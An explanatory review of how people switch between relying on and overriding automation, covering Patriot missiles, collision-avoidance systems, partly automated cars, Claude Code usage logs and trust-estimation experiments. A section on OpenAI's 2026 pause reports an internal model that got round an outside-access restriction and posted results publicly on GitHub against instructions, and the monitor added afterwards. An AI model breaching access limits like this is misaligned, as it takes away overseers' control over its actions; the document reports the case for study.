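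The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 summary on Patriot's performance that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This approach would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

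These numbers change how much a missile symbol on the screen should be trusted, even if the software is equally accurate in both kinds of war. Suppose it recognises every missile, but also mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 flights it will make about four such mistakes:

| | Real missiles | Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles | Share of missile labels that are right |
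|---|---|---|---|
| Few missiles | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Heavy attack | 500 | 4 | 99% |

The effect is real, even though the error rate of one in 10,000 is invented. An operator trained for the case in the second row would be badly calibrated for the first, despite never having seen the software do anything unusual.

We can't tell whether the crew trusted Patriot too much. Their training and the protocol encouraged trust, but nobody measured it, and inferring it from the launch would be circular. The crew might have fired because they fully believed the label, because they had doubts but feared that waiting would get them killed, or because they were simply following the procedure for a track that met all the criteria.

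The crew could have held fire, but they had only a minute and no good independent source of information, so they were much less free than a signaller or a controller. The first account can explain the launch, since waiting seemed dangerous, which would reduce the trust needed to act on the label. The fourth explains it at least as well, because the protocol already favoured the automatic classification. Nothing in the official findings suggests that the crew compared their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves.

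The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Changing the protocol alone would not have been enough, because a crew with more authority but the same poor picture of the airspace would still have had little basis for overruling the computer.

### When someone else sets the threshold

In trained crews, a rule can replace the individual operator's threshold for relying on a system. A commander or regulator weighs the benefits of relying on the system against the harm from its errors, then decides when everyone must use it.

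Suppose ten crews rate their trust in an automatic mode from 30 to 90. If headquarters orders them all into manual control after one battery makes a mistake, they will switch together, including crews that never saw a failure and still rate their trust at 90. Researchers who survey only the crews will find that trust doesn't predict behaviour, because they haven't measured trust at headquarters, which the mistake may well have reduced.

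Rules also affect what crews learn. Crews ordered into manual control stop learning about the automatic mode, while those ordered to keep using a system they distrust may see it perform well and come to trust it more. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues accordingly examined organisation and culture as well as the technology when they studied trust and reliance among Auto-GCAS test pilots.

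Less formal norms might have a similar effect. The rail researchers chose their four centres partly by how much signallers reportedly used ARS. Signallers at the centre reputed for low use spent 9 and 12 percent of the time intervening at its two workstations, while those at the centre reputed for high use spent 4 and 13 percent. With such different traffic and only three sessions per workstation, these figures neither confirm nor rule out a local habit.

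Even an explicit rule leaves room for individual judgement. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while their system was advising a climb. They collided with an aircraft whose system had advised a descent, and 71 people died. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller disagrees, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

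In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) compared this ideal with radar records from the Boston area. When the system advised a climb, pilots met its designers' assumptions about promptness and strength in only 13 percent of cases. In 63 percent they moved in the right direction, but more slowly or gently. In the remaining 24 percent they moved the opposite way. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the advice.

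Nobody recorded those pilots' trust, so we can't tell whether the ones who disobeyed distrusted the system in general or just thought it was wrong about the aircraft they could see. To separate the effect of a rule from the effect of trust, an organisation could introduce a new rule in some units a few months before others and collect trust ratings in all of them. If crews changed their behaviour when the rule took effect but their ratings stayed flat, the rule caused the change. The crews who ignored the rule would be the most informative, because their own trust thresholds might still determine what they do.

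## Do drivers and users of AI agents switch in the same way?

Drivers of partly automated cars and users of AI agents have far less training than signallers or fighter pilots, and they can usually turn the system on or off at will. The car or software can record each switch, so researchers can study thousands of them. Drivers switch many times in one trip, mostly in response to the road, and their overall use changes little over weeks or months. As users of one popular AI agent gain experience, they let it do more without approval but also interrupt it more.

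### Why drivers take over

Most of the evidence on drivers comes from field studies of Level 2 automation, such as Cadillac's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. These systems control speed and steering, but the driver has to keep watching the road and remains responsible.

Pnina Gershon, who led an MIT field study of Super Cruise, had expected drivers to leave the system on until their exit. Instead, they averaged about ten transitions per trip, as Dalgaard reports in *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). If each transition meant that trust had crossed a threshold, a driver's trust would cross it about ten times in an ordinary drive.

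A much larger collection of takeovers suggests a simpler explanation, which is that drivers often take over for routine reasons. A driver who brakes for a red light that the car can't handle, for example, has not been disappointed by the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collects 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic. It excludes those in which the driver soon turned, changed lanes or stopped for a red light or stop sign, along with any whose context was unclear, leaving 6,206, or 38 percent. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driving system, so these drivers may know more about automation than most.

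Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023; not the Yang who ran the memory task) also found many planned takeovers in *Takeover Context Matters*, a field study of 16 men driving with Super Cruise or Autopilot. They sorted 739 takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In about 63 percent, the car continued smoothly at highway speed, and around 40 percent of those takeovers came less than a minute before an exit or a smaller road. When Super Cruise drivers braked hard after taking over and an exit followed, the exit was only 14.5 seconds away on average.

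About 100 of the 739 takeovers (14 percent) happened in slow traffic and led to strong acceleration or a sharp turn of the wheel. Yang and colleagues attribute these takeovers to hard braking by Super Cruise or large steering movements by Autopilot. Of all the takeovers in the sample, these are the most likely to have followed a disappointment. The sample excluded takeovers shorter than ten seconds, so it may have missed many quick corrections.

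Drivers give a similar range of reasons. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) draws on interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or its more capable FSD Beta. Their reasons for disengaging included hazards they saw coming, lane changes and workload, with lack of trust as a separate reason. The study also suggests that a heavy workload may lead people to switch off automation that deserves their trust. We would expect the opposite from a pilot, who hands a job to the automation when the radio gets busy. A driver using Level 2 automation has to watch the car's steering as well as the traffic, so driving by hand may be less work.

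### Telling precaution from lost trust

Drivers may take over as a precaution because they expect trouble on the road, or because they have lost trust in the car. The first account would describe the precaution as a rise in the trust required. Both takeovers look the same in a log, but what the driver does afterwards should differ. Suppose a driver always uses Autopilot on one clear stretch of motorway. If it brakes for no reason and the driver then leaves it off there for a week, lost trust is a good explanation. If the driver takes over for roadworks and switches it back on a mile later, precaution is a better explanation.

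In a field study by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation drove to work with it for six to eight weeks. They used the automation less as driving conditions got worse. Poor conditions included bad weather, construction, emergency vehicles and, most commonly, slow traffic.

Yet Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* that drivers in the Netherlands used automation most on highways when traffic was crawling at 0 to 30 km/h or moving faster than 80 km/h. Slow traffic can be risky because cars keep cutting in, but it is also tedious, which gives drivers a good reason to use automation. The two studies used different cars and different measures of traffic, so their results may not conflict much. Still,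 the difference suggests that nobody can infer a driver's risk threshold from traffic conditions alone.

Wang and Zhou came closer to finding what prompts a takeover at a particular moment. They measured looming, the speed at which a car closes on the one ahead divided by the gap between them. A car closing at 5 metres per second on another 50 metres away has a looming of 0.10 per second. They fitted a model to how people braked in the seconds after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before, when the automation was driving, to estimate what the looming would have been if a person had been braking.

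If the model's driver would have been closing at only 4 metres per second by then, looming would have been 0.08, so the automation's excess is 0.02. Each extra 0.01 raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20 percent, so an excess of 0.02 multiplies them by about 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2), if everything else is equal.

This resembles the second account, in which people compare the automation with themselves, though the comparison is about one second of braking instead of a general opinion. But the model represents how other drivers braked, so it can't show what this driver expected, and nobody asked the drivers about trust. Adding the excess also improved the prediction only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prediction already used current looming and how fast it was growing, which a driver might respond to simply because a collision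 was getting closer.

A driver may have been right to take over even if the danger increases afterward, because braking takes a moment to work and the car ahead may be slowing too. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead. In 78.5 percent of them, the time left before a collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it.

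### What changes as drivers gain experience

Cooper and colleagues asked drivers new to the automation to use it on the interstate as often as they felt comfortable. Overall, they used it more than 70 percent of the time, and individual use ranged from 25 to 99 percent. Neither their use nor how long they waited before switching it back on changed reliably from week to week, although use should have increased if experience raises trust and trust controls use.

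Stapel and colleagues found much the same over 12 weeks. They analysed ten drivers, who first drove by hand for a month and then used the automation as they liked. On highways, the Tesla drivers used automatic steering and speed control together 63 percent of the time, and the BMW drivers 57 percent. Use varied a lot between people, with one BMW driver making 77 percent of trips entirely by hand and another only 20 percent. Stapel and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few to show how drivers in general behave.

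Perhaps people decide how to use the automation within a few drives, before their trust has settled. Stapel and colleagues describe an earlier road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Drivers accepted it within two drives, but their trust kept developing over ten. If use stays the same while trust rises, there could still be a threshold, but it is equally possible that trust has little to do with use.

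Drivers' attention may have changed even though their use of the automation did not. Some of Cooper and colleagues' participants received warnings for looking away or loosening their hold on the wheel, and these warnings became more frequent over the weeks, which the researchers take as a sign of growing comfort with the automation. This would fit the idea of trust as reduced monitoring, since these drivers kept the same form of control but seem to have checked the automation less. However, texting also increased after the first week, with no sign that it increased more when the automation was on. The drivers may just have got used to the car, or to the cameras filming them.

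An analyst could also mistake curiosity for misuse. Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent cars to 120 people for four weeks each in a field study for the US road safety agency, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018). According to Stapel and colleagues, some of these drivers deliberately ignored requests to hold the wheel in the first week to see what the car would do.

Russell and colleagues also tracked drivers' trust in the features each week, while the cars recorded when the features were on. Participants drove 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both steering and speed control active. Weekly ratings can show whether trust and use change in the same direction over time. But they are too infrequent to explain any one switch, since a driver who makes ten trips a week with ten transitions each will switch about a hundred times between ratings.

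### How the car's design affects the log

Drivers also rely on some functions and not others, as the aviators did with their four jobs. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) examined 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers on real roads. The drivers often used Autopilot but made more lane changes by hand than with the automatic feature. Stapel and colleagues' BMW drivers often kept automatic steering on with speed control off, especially at 30 to 80 km/h on the highway. The Tesla drivers couldn't do this, because their cars offered automatic steering only with speed control. A Tesla driver who disliked only the speed control would therefore have had to reject both, and would look more distrustful in the log than a BMW driver with the same opinion.

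A small nudge of the wheel causes a similar problem. In the BMW, the driver could correct the steering without switching it off, while in the Tesla the same nudge ended automatic steering. Only the Tesla's log would record a switch to manual control.

The system's design may also change what drivers do. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes an online survey of 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers may be less willing to intervene when steering switches the system off, because switching it on again is a nuisance. This is the effort of switching described in the fourth account. A driver who rarely steers such a car might look more trusting than one who often steers a car whose system stays on, even if both trust their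 cars equally. The survey relied on what owners reported, and Mueller says there could be many other reasons for the differences.

Researchers who combine driving studies also need to check what "disengagement" means in each one. Wang and Zhou use it to mean that the automation turns off, which may follow from too little trust. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean that the driver takes their hands off the wheel or uses electronics, which may follow from too much trust.

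### How much autonomy users give Claude Code

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes and changes software for its user. By default it asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, but users can let it act without asking.

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed its own usage logs, which makes this field evidence from the product's developer. The comparison of new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures:

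| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code acted entirely without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user. The approval figure for experienced users is for people with about 750 sessions.

A single trust threshold does not easily explain these numbers, because the rates of automatic approval and interruption both rose with experience. If experience made users trust the agent more, they should have interrupted it less often, and if it made them trust the agent less, they should have used automatic approval less often.

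Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users review each action before Claude takes it, so they rarely need to stop it halfway through. Experienced users let it work, watch the result and step in when something goes wrong.

This change could raise both rates by itself. Suppose users interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each step and 21 percent when approval is automatic, regardless of experience. Suppose both kinds of session contain the same number of turns. New users, with 20 percent of their sessions on automatic, would interrupt 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 percent of turns. Experienced users, with 40 percent on automatic, would interrupt 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 percent. These figures match the reported rates, even though experienced users in the example are no more likely than new users to interrupt in either kind of session.

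The 1 and 21 percent rates are invented to fit, and the real rates could be quite different. Experienced users may also set harder tasks or recognise mistakes sooner. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session at each level of experience would show how much of the increase comes from the change in supervision.

Users therefore make at least two decisions: whether to check an action before it happens, and whether to stop work already under way. Trust could affect both, with a different threshold for each. Someone might trust Claude enough to let it start without approval, because they can stop it later, but not enough to leave it unsupervised.

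A user who interrupts Claude isn't necessarily rejecting it either. They may want to add a requirement they forgot, then let it continue. The railway signallers overruled ARS on one train and left it running for the rest. In many cars, by contrast, braking or steering turns off at least part of the automation, so a correction looks the same as a rejection. The attitudes of drivers and users of AI agents may therefore be more similar than they appear from their logs.

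### Reasons for automatic approval other than trust

Anthropic says the gradual increase in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of Anthropic's text, includes the qualification that manual approval is the default. Some of the increase may therefore come from people who had always wanted the agent to have more independence and changed the setting as they got to know the product.

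Users may also turn on automatic approval out of boredom. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Someone who switches for this reason may trust Claude no more than before. The log is also misleading about users who keep clicking, because it suggests careful step-by-step supervision when they may have stopped reading the requests days ago.

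The experienced users may also be different people from most of the new ones. Someone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February 2026 must have averaged about five sessions a day. Anyone who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before that. Suppose half of all new users never approve automatically and the other half do so in 40 percent of sessions, so the average is 20 percent. If everyone in the first half stops using the agent, the average rises to 40 percent, although nobody approves automatically more often than before. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

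More data alone won't show how individual users switch between relying on an agent and rejecting it. A later usage study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. The data are useful for describing typical work, but they include almost no history for most people, so a switch would be hard to find.

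Anthropic also reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between late September and early January, from less than 25 minutes to more than 45. Some users were letting Claude work for long stretches, but the percentile could rise this much without any change in what the typical user does.

### What an independent study would need to measure

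Anthropic's counts of what users did are more reliable than its inference about why they did it. The company has a commercial interest in evidence that people give its product more freedom, and outsiders can't easily check figures from its private logs. But only Anthropic could have counted these switches across the whole product, and it did publish the alternative explanation about default settings.

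Logs from cars and agents can show when a switch happened, how long it lasted, what the system was doing just before and whether the person later went back. In cars, the recorded time can be slightly late because the automation may turn off in response to a decision the driver has already made. When Wang and Zhou's drivers braked or steered during a takeover, 65.6 percent started before the automation turned off, typically by a fraction of a second.

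None of this measures how much the person trusts the agent. A survey of developers could measure trust, but on its own it might not show how trust relates to the settings each person uses. If 60 percent of developers say they trust their agent and 40 percent use automatic approval, the two groups might overlap almost completely or hardly at all. An independent study would need trust ratings and settings from the same people, with a rating shortly before each change of setting. It should also record how much harm a mistake would do in the current project and whether the user is tired of approving requests. If people turned on automatic approval after their trust rose, that would support Anthropic's reading. If their trust stayed flat while their irritation grew, the fourth account would be the better explanation.

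Researchers could also randomly assign users to start with automatic approval on or off. If those who started with it on were much more likely to use it than equally trusting users who started with it off, that would mean many users keep the default.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

An organisation can also change how much freedom an agent has. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew an internal model from its staff and later gave some of them access again. The model could work on a problem for very long periods without help, and OpenAI was monitoring a limited group of employees who used it. This is the company's own account of a single case.

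In one incident, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it got past a restriction on outside access and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI also found that each step in a series could look acceptable even though the series led to a result nobody would have approved. Step-by-step approval, Claude Code's default, is poorly suited to catching this.

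After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the work as a whole and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

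The pause changed how much autonomy OpenAI permitted, but it isn't direct evidence of anyone's trust. OpenAI doesn't report asking its employees how much they trusted the model before or after the pause. Some may have lost trust before access ended, and others may have wanted to keep working, but the decision applied to both groups, as a rule for trained crews would.

A chart would show the model's use falling to zero and later rising again under stricter conditions. This pattern alone would not establish hysteresis, which would mean that OpenAI required more trust to restore access than to leave it in place. OpenAI had changed both the model and its safeguards in the meantime, so it was deciding about a different system. To find hysteresis, a researcher would have to know whether OpenAI would have let the improved version keep running if it had already been in use.

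The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to cut unnecessary interruptions. Each time it pauses a session, the user has to judge whether the model has done something wrong or the monitor has made a mistake. A user who continues may trust the model, distrust the monitor or just want the work finished.

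## Can a switch be detected while it happens?

A log records a switch only after the operator has made it, and asking for a trust rating interrupts the work. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate trust continuously from signals such as heartbeat, gaze, brain activity and mouse clicks. An estimate that didn't use reliance as an input would help distinguish between the four accounts. A gradual decline in estimated trust before a takeover would fit the first or second account, and a sudden drop between two steady levels would fit the two-level version of the third. If estimated trust stayed flat, that would suggest a raised threshold or a cause other than trust.

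An estimate that uses reliance can't separate these cases, because it tends to fall whenever someone rejects the system's advice, whatever their reason.

### From signals to an estimate

To build an estimator, researchers usually record signals, cut the recording into short windows, and reduce each window to numbers called features, such as average heart rate. They then fit a model that predicts people's reported trust from the features, and test it on data they did not use to fit it. Because the model is fitted to ratings, it predicts what people would have reported, and any faults in the rating scale affect its predictions.

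Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, followed these steps in a laboratory task. Twelve participants supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. Every 30 seconds the system classified the data from two satellites. Participants could let a classification pass, or open the images and click to agree or disagree. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so checking the system took time from that work.

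The 12 participants each worked with four systems, one per day. Two of the systems were correct 67 percent of the time and two were correct 84 percent of the time. At each level of reliability, one system used terse, robotic language and the other used natural language. The task paused every 45 seconds so that participants could rate their trust on a slider. Each participant gave eight ratings per trial and completed six trials a day, for a total of 2,304 observations across all participants.

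Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The researchers added clicks and background questionnaires, which gave them 680 features. An automatic procedure then selected the useful ones, an average of 320.

For the test, the researchers held back one of the six trials from every session, fitted the model to the other five and predicted the ratings in the missing trial. They did this ten times with different random choices and measured accuracy with a statistic called Q²:

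Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average rating)

Q² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. The average Q² here was 0.64, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures imply that always guessing the average would have given a typical error of about 0.21, so the model reduced the error by about 40 percent.

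### Unseen trials and unseen people

Predicting an unseen trial is easier than predicting an unseen person, because the model already has five trials from the same person with the same system on the same day. It can do well by learning each person's usual level of trust. Suppose six people's trust ratings average 0.8 and another six people's average 0.3, and each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that always predicted each person's average would miss every change in that person's trust, but it would still have a Q² of 1 − 0.1² ÷ (0.25² + 0.1²), or 0.86.

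The real model followed changes better than that, since its predictions generally moved in the same direction as the ratings. But the predictions got worse when Rindfuss and colleagues held out all of a person's data. The model also had trouble with people whose trust changed sharply. In one of the ten tests, the typical error was 0.21 for a participant with large swings, compared with 0.07 for the participant it predicted best. People with large swings are the most likely to cross a threshold, so the average error understates how much this weakness matters for detecting switches.

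The model's inputs are a bigger problem for testing the accounts. They include how often participants agreed with the system, ignored its classifications or opened the images to check. One candidate input was a rating, after each trial, of how much the participant had relied on the system's recommendations. The model may be useful for monitoring operators, but its estimate isn't independent of reliance. Refitting it without those inputs would show how much the bodily signals contribute on their own.

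The researchers also computed the estimates after the experiment, not while people worked. Even a live version with 45-second windows couldn't show whether trust fell ten seconds before or after a takeover.

### Trust in brain networks

*An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) predicted trust from brain activity alone, which avoids the problem of using reliance as an input. In the laboratory task, ten students watched a simulated robot arm place coloured cubes on a rack, in a scenario set aboard the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy varied between 90 and 30 percent. Participants could move a trust slider whenever they wished, and each did so between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

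The researchers compared two ways of turning recordings from 62 scalp electrodes into features. Signal power measures the strength of activity in each region, while network measures describe which regions are active in step. To build the network, the researchers linked two electrodes if the timing between their signals stayed stable over 0.4 seconds. They then calculated properties of the network, such as how many of the possible links existed and how much the electrodes clustered.

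With models fitted separately to each person, a network of frontal and central electrodes gave smaller errors than signal power for all ten people, although the improvement was tiny for some. The largest improvement, about 67 percent, was measured against a poor baseline. The reported figures imply that the signal-power model for that participant had a typical error of about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is worse than always guessing 0.5.

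This test was also easier than predicting an unseen trial. Bales and colleagues held back a random tenth of each person's data. Because some participants moved the slider back and forth before settling, a held-back report could come from almost the same moment as one used to fit the model. The network measures also had a smaller advantage for several of the people whose trust ratings changed fastest.

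Brain activity may be independent of reliance but not specific to trust. If trust fell mainly when the arm misplaced a cube, a brain response to seeing any mistake would predict the trust ratings. An experimenter could check this by showing people the same mistake in a task where it mattered and one where it didn't. If the ratings differed between the two tasks, a measure of trust should differ too.

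### A metric for a whole aircraft team

Another approach is to look for trust in how a team coordinates. Researchers developed one coordination metric using a simulator in which three people, or people and an apparently autonomous agent, fly a remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. A navigator supplies the route, a pilot sets the speed and altitude, and a payload operator takes the pictures. An experimenter secretly plays the agent and can spread trust or distrust to the human teammates through messages and behaviour.

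The navigator first sends information about each target. The pilot and payload operator then agree on a speed and altitude, and the payload operator reports whether the photograph is good. The researchers mapped the points in this cycle where one person depends on another, because a loss of trust should disturb the work there. They used the simulator's log to record what every member was doing each second, such as the pilot turning while the navigator sent a route.

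They combined these events by calculating the mutual information between each pair's actions and the state of the whole team. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a team is equally likely to be in either of two states, the mutual information ranges from zero, when a pair's actions reveal nothing about the state, to 1 bit, when they always reveal it.

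The researchers expected distrust to reduce each pair's influence on the team. In one team, the navigator and payload operator had considerably less influence as a pair in a mission after distrust spread than in one before it, but the navigator and pilot had more. In another team, the navigator spread distrust to the payload operator, and that pair's influence dropped during the mission.

These two examples show that the metric can change from moment to moment, but not that it measures trust. A team might coordinate differently because of practice or a harder route, so the comparison needs teams that fly the same missions without any distrust. The state of the whole team also includes what the pair is doing, so the team's state and the pair's behavior will always be somewhat related. And since the metric comes from how people work together, using it to infer trust is circular in the same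 way as inferring trust from reliance.

### Changing what the operator sees

Some systems act on an estimate of trust while the person is still working. Akash, McMahon and colleagues built one that changes how much information it shows (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, 2020). In their online laboratory task, people searched 15 buildings as quickly as possible while a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty. The robot was right 70 percent of the time. It could show its advice alone, with a bar indicating danger, or with both the bar and seven thermal images.

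A hidden-state model, fitted to data from 196 people, estimated trust from whether a person followed a robot's advice and workload from how long the person took to decide. After each decision, the system updated both estimates and chose the display it expected to best balance correct and fast decisions. When the designers put most weight on correct decisions, the system showed images if the person very probably had high trust, so that the person could catch the robot's mistakes. When speed and correctness had equal weight, it never showed the images.

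The researchers tested three versions on 197 other people. Participants made the best decisions when the display always showed the images, but they were slow. The adaptive versions fell between the advice-only display and the full display in both decision quality and speed, so they let a designer choose a compromise but didn't remove the trade-off. Comparing them with a display that changed at random, or based only on the type of advice, would have shown whether the estimate of trust helped.

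The trust estimate is nearly a record of compliance. In the model, people with high trust follow the advice 98 percent of the time and people with low trust reject it more than 99 percent of the time. But people may also reject advice because of the task's payoffs. If the robot is right 70 percent of the time, following its advice to wear light armour takes an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, against 7 in heavy armour. Going by the advice alone, people should accept it only if the robot is right more than 80 percent of the time. Advice to wear heavy armour is worth following even at 70 percent. Someone whose trust stayed the same could therefore follow one kind of advice and reject the other, as the first account predicts, but the model would count the rejection as a loss of trust.

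### Prompting the operator to think again

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, used a simpler trigger. Participants in their online experiment inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, choosing automatic or manual inspection at each checkpoint. Automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time until a storm began after the sixth checkpoint, and 50 percent afterwards. Participants who inspected manually were right more than 80 percent of the time.

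The system gave a prompt when someone chose automatic inspection while it was worse than manual, if they had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups received different prompts and a fifth received none. An indicator on everyone's screen showed the automation's reliability throughout. The 116 people who got far enough to be included chose manual inspection this often:

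| Prompt | Good weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |

The change was statistically significant in every group that received a prompt, but not in the group without one. People who saw the written warning were also better than the unprompted group at telling damaged roads from undamaged ones. Their overall accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 60 percent for the unprompted group, although accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

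Okamura and Yamada designed the trigger on the assumption that the second account is correct. They infer from every automatic choice that the person trusts the drone more than themselves. But automatic inspection was expected to take 10 seconds instead of 15, and participants had a time limit, so someone in a hurry might have chosen it even if they doubted the drone. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that automation has benefits besides accuracy and suggest adjusting the rule to allow for them.

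The written warning said that the choice "might not be a good idea", which is close to telling people what to do. They may have followed that advice without trusting the drone any less. Trust ratings before and after the prompt would help to show whether trust fell. The system could also identify when automatic inspection was worse only because the experimenters had set the inspection's reliability. A working system would have to estimate that reliability as well.

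This experiment tested only misuse. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada also consider people who trust a system too little. In an online drone experiment with 70 participants, a simple prompt helped with both problems.

### A robot with trust limits

A machine can also change its own behaviour instead of trying to change the operator's. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, tested this with a simulated robot and three simulated operators. The robot had to drive across a town. One operator cared mostly about speed, one about avoiding obstacles and one about both.

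In *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha describe a robot that adds up to one point to a trust score when it completes a command, and subtracts up to one point when it fails or the operator interrupts it. At +5 the robot classifies its behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it. At −5 it tries a different speed or distance from obstacles and resets the score. Floyd and colleagues chose these limits to allow some fluctuation while still classifying behaviour quickly, so the limits are design settings rather than estimates of people's thresholds.

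With a random search, the robot tried an average of 20.3 behaviours before satisfying the operator who wanted speed, 2.8 for the one who wanted safety and 27.0 for the one who wanted both. When it could also draw on its records of earlier searches, the averages fell to 1.6, 1.3 and 1.8. The robot settled on higher speeds for the first operator and kept further from obstacles for the second.

Under these limits, the robot can still keep a behaviour that its operator dislikes. Suppose every command counts for a full point and the operator interrupts 40 percent of them at random. The chance of reaching +5 before −5 is 0.6⁵ ÷ (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 88 percent, so the robot would usually keep the behaviour.

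Real interruptions are also harder to interpret. Floyd and colleagues assume that a change in goals is rarely the reason an operator interrupts. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users did, but they also let it do more without approval. A robot that subtracted a point for each interruption would have misjudged their trust.

### False alarms when switches are rare

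None of these experiments tested whether an estimate of trust can predict a takeover. Prediction would be difficult in ordinary work even with a fairly accurate detector, because an operator may switch only a few times a day.

Suppose a detector checks an operator every 45 seconds during an eight-hour shift, which makes 640 checks. Four of them come just before the operator rejects the system because of lost trust. The detector catches 90 percent of those, and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the others:

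| What happens next | Checks | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rejects the system | 4 | 3.6 |
| The operator does not | 636 | 31.8 |

The operator would receive an alert about every 14 minutes, and only about one in ten would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to below 0.6 percent.

If each alert triggered a prompt, the operator might start ignoring the prompts or switch them off, as some F-16 pilots did with early ground warnings. A silent change to the display would be less annoying, but it could still add information the operator didn't need.

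Designers could require two checks in a row to detect a switch before the system gives a warning. If errors in successive checks were unrelated and the signs of lost trust lasted through both, the detector would catch about 3.2 of the four switches and give about 1.6 false alarms. About two-thirds of its warnings would be right, but they would come 45 seconds later, perhaps after the operator had taken over. Errors from body sensors are also likely to be related, because a loose electrode can spoil every reading until someone fixes it.
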